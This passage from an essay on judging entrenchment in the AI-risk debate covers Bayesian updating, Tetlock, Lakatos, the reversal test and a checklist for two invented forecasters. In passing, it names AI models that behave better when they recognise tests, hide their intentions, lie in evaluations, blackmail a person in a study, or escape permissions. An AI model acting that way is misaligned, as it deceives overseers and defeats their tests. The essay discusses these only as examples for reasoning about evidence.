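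A person with a valid defence of her theory after a failed prediction should still lose some confidence in it. Suppose she is 70 percent confident in a theory that gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening this year, while the alternatives give it 10 percent. If the year ends without the event, she can keep the theory and say she was wrong only about timing, but her confidence in it should fall to 51 percent.

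Tetlock used odds that experts had stated beforehand to calculate how far their confidence should fall after a surprise, then compared that with how far it fell. He divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Collins reports that in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by a result moved about 59 percent as far as they should have, and hedgehogs moved 19 percent. In this example, a fox's confidence would fall only to about 59 percent and a hedgehog's to about 66. Both camps in the AI debate include hedgehogs, many of whom will probably move too little even if they have nothing to lose by changing their minds.

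Saying in advance what would change one's mind is worth little if one is almost certain it will never happen. A worried person who promises to relax after superintelligence has existed safely for ten years risks little, as does a sceptic who promises to worry once an AI has killed a million people. But people also sometimes honestly misjudge how they would react. Participants in the 2023 forecasting project gave quite different answers to the same conditional question after an hour's thought than after ten minutes.

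A bet makes being wrong cost money, but bets on catastrophe itself reveal little about a person's confidence. A worried person could take $1,000 from a sceptic now and promise to repay $2,000 in ten years if everyone is still alive. With a bank loan at 4 percent interest, she would repay only about $1,480 in the same circumstances, so she has a good reason to refuse the bet however worried she is. Bets on nearer events, such as whether a particular test will find deception in next year's models, avoid this problem. Even then, a rich person may bet for publicity, and a poor one may decline because she can't afford to lose.

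### Whether a revised view predicts anything new

People with good theories also adjust them after a failure, so an observer needs a way to tell a useful adjustment from an excuse. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging the whole series of versions a theory goes through, which he called a research programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme has a "hard core" of central claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails.

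Lakatos calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that nobody expected. It is also empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A series that fails either condition is degenerating. In the worst cases, the new version only redefines words so that an earlier failure no longer counts.

Suppose a safety researcher predicted that the next generation of models would behave badly in tests, and they behaved well. She could say that the models recognize tests and behave better in them. This implies that the same models will behave worse if researchers hide the signs of a test, which is a new prediction they can check. She could instead say that the models are hiding their intentions so well that no test will reveal them until it is too late. That might be true, but it predicts nothing that her critics don't also predict.

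A sceptic who predicted that AI would never do original mathematics faces a similar choice once it does. She could say that AI succeeds at tasks whose answers a computer can check, which implies that it will keep struggling with equally difficult open-ended work. Or she could say that the AI was not really reasoning, which changes only what she means by "reasoning".

More examples of a familiar pattern don't count as new facts. Lakatos writes that if a person already knows that one swan is white, the theory that all swans are white only leads her to more white swans. A sceptic makes no progress by collecting a fifty-first silly answer from a chatbot, and neither does a worried person by collecting a fifty-first example of a model lying in a test.

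Lakatos's standard also depends on what rival views predict. The astronomer Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, which no competing theory could do so precisely. Lakatos contrasts this with Marxists, who explained events such as the Hungarian uprising of 1956 only after they had happened. A member of the alarmed camp who correctly predicted that AI would improve at programming deserves credit over sceptics who denied it, but not over a sceptic who predicted the same thing and thinks AI will be safe.

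A programme can look degenerate for a long time and still be right. If the earth moves round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. Until then, his supporters had to say that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. They were right, though it must have sounded like an excuse. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme could recover.

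Someone whose theory of AI risk is degenerating, in that it has stopped producing new predictions, doesn't have to join the other side. She could say that she doesn't know how dangerous AI is. Lakatos writes that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", which might suggest that people should keep a bad theory until they find a better one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably didn't always mean this, because he seems to have thought it reasonable to abandon Marxism without having another theory of capitalism's fate.

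### The same study with the opposite result

The reversal test asks whether a person would have accepted the same study if it had come out the other way. It comes from *Considering the opposite* (1984), in which Lord, Lepper and Preston told some students evaluating research on the death penalty to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its result had supported the other side. This reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair as possible. That instruction probably doesn't help much because most people think they are already fair.

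A critic may reasonably trust a surprising study less than an expected one, for the Bayesian reasons discussed earlier, so an observer shouldn't demand equal trust. But the critic should count the same flaws as serious whatever a study finds. A critic who dismisses a study in which an AI blackmails someone because the scenario is artificial should also dismiss an equally artificial study in which the AI refuses to. If company funding discredits a reassuring study, it should also discredit an alarming one from the same company.

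An observer can search a person's public record for pairs of studies that used similar methods and reached opposite results, and compare what the person wrote about each. The observer needs several pairs, because a single inconsistency may come from haste. A cleaner test is to show people a study's method, ask them to list its flaws, and only then reveal the result. An entrenched person could still find new flaws after seeing the result, but everyone would notice.

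The test can mislead when one result of a study is much more informative than the other. Suppose a safety evaluation detects a dangerous tendency 30 percent of the time when a model has it and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when it doesn't. Someone who initially thought the model was 50 percent likely to have the tendency should move to 97 percent after a positive result but only to 41 percent after a negative one. She would be right to treat the positive result as nearly decisive and the negative one as weak evidence, even though both came from the same method.

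She would still be wrong to ignore the negative result completely. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That position has the same flaw as being reassured by both a company's alarming reports and its silence. Sceptics make the same mistake if they count each harmless model as evidence of safety and each harmful one as only an engineering fault.

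### Concessions and separate claims

People who care more about accuracy than about their standing will sometimes say things their own side dislikes. A concession is good evidence that someone has this priority if she lost money, friends or influence by making it, and if she made it before events forced her to. An observer can check whom the concession annoyed. A safety campaigner takes a risk when she tells her donors that a frightening experiment had a serious flaw. She risks almost nothing by admitting only that some people exaggerate, and the admission may make her seem more trustworthy.

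Even a concession that offends a person's usual audience can be a misleading sign of openness to evidence, because it may win them a larger audience elsewhere. Former members of either camp can find eager readers in the other. A lack of such concessions is also weak evidence of entrenchment, since a person may have been right about most things or may have corrected colleagues in private.

A related sign is whether a person changes her views on capability, danger and policy separately, since evidence about one often has little bearing on the others. If she takes her camp's side on each of five seemingly unrelated questions, an observer might suspect that she is following the camp. If the questions were independent and evenly balanced, all five answers would fall on the same side only one time in sixteen. But the questions may not be independent. Someone who distrusts all predictions of sudden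 change will doubt both rapid progress and sudden catastrophe, and is consistent in doing so.

Someone's beliefs can also change in ways that offset each other, so that the conclusion stays the same. For example, a sceptic who doubted that very capable AI would arrive might accept that it will, but then decide that it is harmless. If she can't name any good news about safety to support this, it looks as if she worked backwards from her overall estimate of the risk.

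### The risks that are hardest to analyse

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has observed that people who study threats to human survival worry most about the threats that are hardest to analyse. For example, they worry more about misaligned AI than about climate change. Climate scientists have tested models and historical data, while the case about AI relies much more on abstract argument and analogy. This looks like a sign of entrenchment, because people can easily hold on to a worry that nobody can check.

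Garfinkel offers an innocent explanation for why the threats that worry someone most may be the ones she can't analyse. When she first hears about a serious threat, she might reasonably give it about a 10 percent chance of leading to an existential catastrophe by default. If she could study it thoroughly, she would probably find it was not so dangerous. Suppose she begins with ten threats at 10 percent each and can fully analyse five of them. There is a 59 percent chance that all five turn out to be harmless. In that case, the five she can't analyse stay at 10 percent and end up at the top of her list, even though she has treated all ten the same way.

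Where evidence is weak, people's estimates depend largely on where they started. Garfinkel notices that some people start near 50 percent and others, including himself, start low, which is much the same split over the burden of proof that the 2023 forecasting project found. Someone who has worried about AI for fifteen years may therefore have kept her estimate because little has happened to settle the question, and the same is true of a sceptic who began at 0.1 percent. Neither can treat having held an estimate for that long as evidence that it is correct.

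### Years, calm, fervour and money

Critics in both camps often use signs that are easier to see than these, and most of them are weak.

People who work on a subject for years gain knowledge, but they also become invested in their views. Garfinkel thinks views harden the longer and more publicly a person holds them, so a respected expert's continued belief in a claim he argued for fifteen years ago is only slightly stronger evidence than his having argued for it then. Garfinkel first suggested giving extra weight to junior academics. After a reader objected that younger people are too easily impressed by new fashions, he guessed that the most reliable experts would have studied a subject for at least a few years but less than a couple of decades.

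Calm and fervour depend on temperament and on how vividly a person imagines the danger. Carlsmith accepted the arguments about AI risk for years without feeling afraid. He once asked someone how to picture AI killing people, but the answer, "whirling knives", didn't help. He became more frightened later, when he used new models that were about as good as he had expected. His feelings changed without much new evidence, so a listener who judged his reasons by his tone would have misjudged them both when he was calm and when he was afraid.

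Financial interest is usually compatible with both entrenchment and justified confidence, because honest people also take jobs and buy shares that match their beliefs. An observer has better grounds for suspicion if someone's stated view changes soon after her income does, with no new evidence in between.

Several weak signs can add up if they are independent. Three such signs, each 1.3 times as common among entrenched people as among people with justified confidence, would raise an observer's credence that someone is entrenched from 50 to 69 percent. But long service, high income and a public reputation usually occur together, so an observer who counts them as three independent signs will be too suspicious of almost every senior person in the field.

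### A checklist for two invented people

Helen belongs to the alarmed camp and Omar to the dismissive camp. Each has worked on AI risk for fifteen years, written a book and made some bad predictions. In 2020 Helen put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 24 percent and Omar put it at 0.8 percent. Neither estimate had changed by 2026, although both people had raised the chance that very capable AI will arrive by 2050 from 40 to 80 percent and halved the chance of catastrophe if it does, Helen from 60 to 30 percent and Omar from 2 to 1 percent. On this evidence alone, an observer could suspect both of working backwards from a fixed conclusion.

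| Question | Helen | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| What do they expect to say in two years? | "Probably 35 percent, once people see the next models" | A 5 percent chance of 4 percent, and otherwise about 0.6 percent |
| How far did their 40 short-range forecasts move, for an uncertainty reduction of 6? | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Did they say in advance what would halve their estimate of the danger? | No | Yes, a particular safety result, which researchers later achieved |
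| Has their revised view predicted anything new? | Nothing that her critics didn't also predict | That agents with tighter permissions would escape less often even as they became more capable, which was right |
| Do they apply the same standards to opposite results? | She rejected a reassuring study as artificial after praising an alarming one with the same design | He called both studies artificial |
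| What have they conceded, and at what cost? | A wrong date, which her donors forgave | An error in his book's main chapter, which lost him a lecture tour |

Omar's estimate stayed the same because two pieces of news cancelled out, and he had said in 2020 how he would react to one of them. His expectations for the next two years also average to 0.8 percent, as they should. Helen expects to become more worried than she is now, has been surprised too often, and can't say what made her halve her estimate of the danger. Her 24 percent therefore deserves less weight than a similar figure from someone with a better record. These judgments would be the same if Omar were the worried one and Helen the sceptic.

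Helen may still be closer to the truth about AI, and anyone can check her arguments without trusting her. Her results don't show that fifteen years of investment caused the problem, since some people forecast badly on every subject. If she has also forecast elections, in which she has nothing at stake, the observer could run the movement test on those forecasts. Too much movement there would suggest she forecasts badly in general, while a good result would make her investment in AI risk a more likely cause.
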